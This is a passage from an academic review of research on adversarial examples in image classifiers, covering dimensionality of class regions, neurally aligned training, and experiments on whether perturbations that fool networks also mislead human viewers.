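Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared networks with people using a method that doesn't rely on importance maps. For each category, they studied the set of all images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient upward until the network's confidence passed 90%. They then estimated the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the sampled images vary.

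One estimate is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one direction. It equals 3 for three directions with equal variance and is close to 1 when one direction has most of the variance.

The researchers tested 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, each made up of 3,072 numbers. An ordinary network's sets had about 3,060 dimensions, so they varied in nearly every possible direction. More robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the lowest averages were about 250, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a category. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet50's sets had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs, and the number again fell as robustness increased.

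Most of the sampled images look like noise to people. Only the most robust networks produced recognizable images, and only for the categories with the fewest dimensions. A network that classified 71% of photographs correctly under attack produced recognizable deer, dogs and horses from sets with 80, 133 and 140 dimensions. A network that classified 43% correctly had at least 1,397 dimensions in every category and produced only noise.

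Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes the vulnerability, because a set that spreads in almost every direction lies close to any image. In a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension grows to the full 3,072. The evidence from real networks is correlational, since nobody trained a network to reduce the set's dimension and then tested its robustness. Like the aligned gradients, this evidence suggests that robust training brings networks closer to human perception, though still far from it.

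### Training on brain responses

A network can also learn from recordings of the human brain. In *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned Models*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to match responses in successive areas of the human visual system. In earlier work, this kind of training had made networks more resistant to attacks, and training on higher visual areas had helped more.

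The researchers tested whether a preference for coarser detail explains this. Networks matched to higher brain areas did rely less on fine detail, which noise easily disrupts. But when the researchers trained other networks to have the same preference without brain data, those networks did not become more robust or represent images in a more human-like way. It therefore remains unclear why brain data helps, and the study does not measure where the attacks alter the image.

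### Why the two properties rise together here but not in the survey

Harmonizing and adversarial training raised both tolerance and alignment, but among ordinary models, those with higher tolerance had lower alignment. The linear formula for the smallest attack suggests why the two need not rise together. A higher score or a flatter gradient can raise tolerance without moving the steepest slopes onto the object.

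If ordinary training leads a model to use the background as well as the object, its score for the correct category and its tolerance may both rise, while part of the gradient moves to the background. Moayeri and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small experiment. They tinted CIFAR-10 photographs slightly red for five categories and slightly green for the other five, and varied how reliably the tint matched the category. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the test photographs had the tint too. It is unknown whether shortcuts such as backgrounds also made the 283 models harder to fool, but this would produce the pattern in the survey.

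Both training methods shape the model's gradient, and the harmonizer does so explicitly. For adversarial training, *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers an explanation based on off-manifold robustness, meaning stability under changes that make an image look less like a natural photograph. If training makes the model less sensitive to those changes, the remaining gradient points toward changes that could appear in a natural photograph, such as a different face. The paper also distinguishes robust networks from "excessively robust" ones, so more robustness need not always make gradients more human-like.

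Training against small attacks also does not determine how a network labels images very different from any photograph. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why, among 17 robust ImageNet networks, the more robust ones agreed no better with people about ambiguous computer-generated pictures.

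## Experiments with people: do the same changes mislead human viewers?

Linsley and colleagues value adversarial alignment largely for its expected effect on people. They argue that an attack on diagnostic features "will affect humans like it does DNNs" (deep neural networks) and would then lose its force, but they did not test this on people. The abstract of the 2025 workshop paper by Feng and colleagues repeats the findings on tolerance and alignment but omits this prediction.

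### Location, noticing and recognition

Adversarial alignment measures only whether a change falls on the parts of an image that people use to recognize the object. The change could still be too faint to notice, and a viewer who notices it could still name the object correctly.

Some researchers ask people directly whether they notice the changes. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants saw bird photographs in five versions, from unaltered to changed by up to 8 levels out of 255 per pixel, and judged whether each was perturbed. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 attacked pictures with the originals. Larger changes were easier to see, but changes that people did not find annoying could still fool the networks. Neither task required people to name what was in the picture, so the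 answers don't show whether the attacks affected recognition.

A person checking a model's decisions can reject an image if they notice tampering, but if the attack misleads them too, they will approve the model's wrong label, which helps the attacker. Linsley and colleagues treat both noticing an attack and being misled by it as weakening the attack. That is right when the attacker needs people to recognize the original object, for example in a banned picture meant to get past an automatic filter.

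Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, mention attacks that make a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A car that acted on this label without a person checking the image would not stop, whatever a person would have seen in it.

### The 2022 timed experiment

The animal experiment by Fel and colleagues tested human recognition with partly hidden photographs, not attacks. Its 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each photograph showed an animal. Nobody saw the same photograph twice, so a clearer version could not help them recognize a mostly hidden one.

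The researchers chose the visible pixels with maps from Clicktionary, the earlier game with two human players, not ClickMe. The results show how much more accurate people become as they see more of the features that other people marked. The researchers varied only how much of the important area was visible and did not show an equal amount of unimportant area for comparison, so the team's 2018 experiment, which compared two kinds of map, is better evidence that the marked locations matter.

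Both experiments hid parts of the pictures instead of altering them, so neither establishes how a perturbation would affect people. The 2022 task was also coarse. If an attack made people mistake a monkey for a dog, their answer would still count as correct because both are animals.

### Subtle attacks on ordinary models

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether perturbations made for models can sway people at all. Elsayed and Mozer, who worked on the study, describe it for a general audience on Google DeepMind's website.

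In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly before a high-contrast pattern replaced it. They then chose between the true category and the one the attack aimed for, such as dog and cat. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size but removed most of its effect on networks. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the unflipped perturbation than with the flipped one.

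Changes this large may simply have hidden parts of the object. In a version without a time limit, participants choosing between cat and dog still misclassified 13.5% of attacked pictures, compared with 8.9% of control pictures.

Three further experiments, with about 390 people each, used changes of only 2 to 16 levels and no time limit. In one of them, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelet, each altered toward a different category. People favored the version altered toward "cat" when asked which looked more like a cat, and the other version when asked about the other category, so a general preference for the more distorted picture can't explain their choices.

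The effect on people was small. At 2 levels, people chose as the attack predicted on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the attack did so on 85.3%. If the perturbation determined some answers and the rest were coin flips, it determined 4% of the human answers (0.04 + 0.96/2 = 0.52) and about 71% of the network's.

Elsayed and Mozer report that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. When participants instead classified attacked pictures one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels. An attack can therefore influence people's choices without changing what they think the picture shows.

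One result fits poorly with the idea that an attack's location determines how much it affects people. In a comparison at 16 levels, Veerabadran and colleagues asked 396 participants which of two attacked pictures looked more like the target category. Participants tended to choose attacks made with a self-attention network, the design behind ViTs, over attacks made with a convolutional network (CNN). Yet in the 2023 survey, attacks on ViTs were less aligned with human maps than attacks on CNNs.

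The self-attention network's perturbations contained stronger edges, and the difference in edge strength was weakly correlated with people's choices (0.16). The form of a perturbation, as well as its location, may therefore influence viewers. This is only a hint, because the researchers compared just one network of each design and did not measure the adversarial alignment of either.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers some evidence that attacks target the features people use, in both form and location. Averaging the perturbations that several networks produced for one picture revealed features that people could easily recognize. The part of the perturbation along the object's contours also fooled models much better than the part on the background. Attacks on ordinary networks may therefore contain structure that is meaningful to people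 but hard to see under noise specific to each network.

### Attacks on robust models

Attacks on adversarially trained networks can affect people far more than attacks on ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked an ordinary ResNet50 and three adversarially trained versions, using the same set of l2 perturbation sizes for each. They showed the pictures for 200 milliseconds to 119 people, who chose among nine animal categories.

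At an l2 size of 30, attacks on the ordinary network had little effect on people's answers. Attacks on a network trained with perturbations of size 3 made people stop choosing the original category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category, within the same size limit, had no such effect. The disruption was about as strong at all viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing does not explain it.

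These changes are larger than the subtle ones in the Google DeepMind study. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130. A change of size 30, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, would shift each value by 0.077 (30/√150,528), or about 20 levels out of 255. The researchers estimate that random noise of that size does not stop people from recognizing objects.

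Because the attacks were equal in size, their different effects on people must have come from the pattern of the changes. Gaziv and colleagues did not compare these patterns with ClickMe maps, so location, shape and color could all have contributed. Attacks on more robust networks did not always influence people more. For attacks of the same size, those on a network trained with perturbations of size 10 disrupted people's answers less than those on the network trained with perturbations of size 3.

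Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to make people err as often as a second network trained in the same way. This gap is a problem for the 2023 prediction, because perturbation tolerance measures the smallest attack that fools the model. An attack of that size would probably leave most viewers' answers unchanged, even if a stronger version would mislead them.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined the attacks that succeeded against a very robust CIFAR-10 network, which classified 73.71% of test pictures correctly when attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Their accuracy was 25% lower on these pictures than on the unaltered versions.

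The researchers estimate average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label the 7,371 pictures the network got right. This implies that people correctly labeled about 64% of the pictures that fooled the network.

Bartoldson and colleagues, with GPT-4 as a fourth rater, classed 727 pictures as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Most of the people made the same mistake as the network on about 280 of these (39%). The 2023 prediction holds for those 280, but they are only 11% of the pictures the network got wrong. The raters were also not independent of the project, and they saw no pictures from attacks on an ordinary network for comparison.

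Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the benchmark, since a network that labels them as people do should not be marked wrong. Removing them raised their network's score to 79.49%. The correction makes sense for measuring how human-like a model is, but it would not help a user whose system acted on the wrong label.

### How the choice of answers affects agreement

Agreement between people and networks also depends on the answers participants can choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reported that people can anticipate the labels networks give to images designed to fool the networks. In one experiment with 48 possible labels, about 90% of participants chose the network's label more often than chance.

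In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. Under the original scoring method, 45% of participants would have counted as agreeing with the network even if they could not see the images.

They then ran new experiments with different labels. Participants chose between a network's label for an image and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, participants chose the network's label for 49.8% of the images. When the alternatives also fitted the image superficially, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, a network confidently classified an image with a bright orange curve as a volcano, and the alternatives included "lighter" and "table lamp".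 For another set of images, which looked like television static, agreement was at chance.

Most of these images never contained a real object, so the figures do not transfer directly to small changes in photographs. But the caution also applies to Gaziv and colleagues' nine categories. Their participants could not answer "none of these", so the 90% disruption may include pictures in which people saw no clear animal. This is a weaker explanation for the results of attacks aimed at one category, because people chose that category 60% of the time. That figure might still have been lower if the options had included closer alternatives, such as "wolf" beside "dog".

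### Pictures that divide robust models

Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two adversarially trained models give different, confident answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two models' answers without a time limit, and ten of them judged each picture.

The researchers compared four models in all six possible pairs. Each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so people were not just guessing.

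The four models' match rates must average 50%, however human-like the models are. When two models give opposite answers and a person picks one of them, exactly one model matches the person. The match rates in each pair therefore add up to 100%, and each model appears in the same number of pictures.

A model that processed the pictures as people do would have outscored the others. In the researchers' simulation, such a model matched 85.5% to 87.9% of human choices. Among the real models, the most uneven split within a pair was 57.9% to 42.1%, and no split differed reliably from an even one.

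The researchers also tested 17 robust models that they had not used to make the pictures, so these models' average was not fixed at 50%. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models were therefore a little over halfway from chance to human agreement.

These results do not contradict those of Gaziv and colleagues, because the pictures Reznik and colleagues used were not slightly altered photographs. They also did not test ordinary models, which might have done worse. But their search found weaknesses specific to each model, on pictures that people classified consistently. An attacker could similarly search for changes that fool a harmonized model without misleading viewers.

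### The missing test

None of these researchers showed people attacks on a harmonized model. A direct test would attack ordinary, harmonized and adversarially trained versions of one network at equal l2 size and compare how often people misidentify the objects. Gaziv and colleagues have already compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet50. Linsley and colleagues have trained a harmonized ResNet50, which researchers could add to the same procedure.

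The test should also include the smallest attack that fools each model, to show whether people fail when the model does. Attacks of equal size would show only which model's attacks mislead people most. Flipped perturbations and random noise of the same size would serve as controls. Participants should choose from several plausible labels, including the model's wrong answer, or say that they cannot tell. A separate group could judge only whether each picture had been altered.

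Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of location, because attacks on the three networks may also differ in their edges, colors and coarseness. Researchers could split a single attack into the part on the diagnostic features and the part elsewhere, then scale both to the same l2 size. If the 2023 prediction is correct, the part on the diagnostic features should cause more human errors, and those errors should tend to match the model's.

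An experiment would need roughly 700 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. In practice it would need more, because answers from the same person or about the same photograph are related. Collecting enough should still be feasible, since each participant in the study by Gaziv and colleagues judged 100 test pictures per session.
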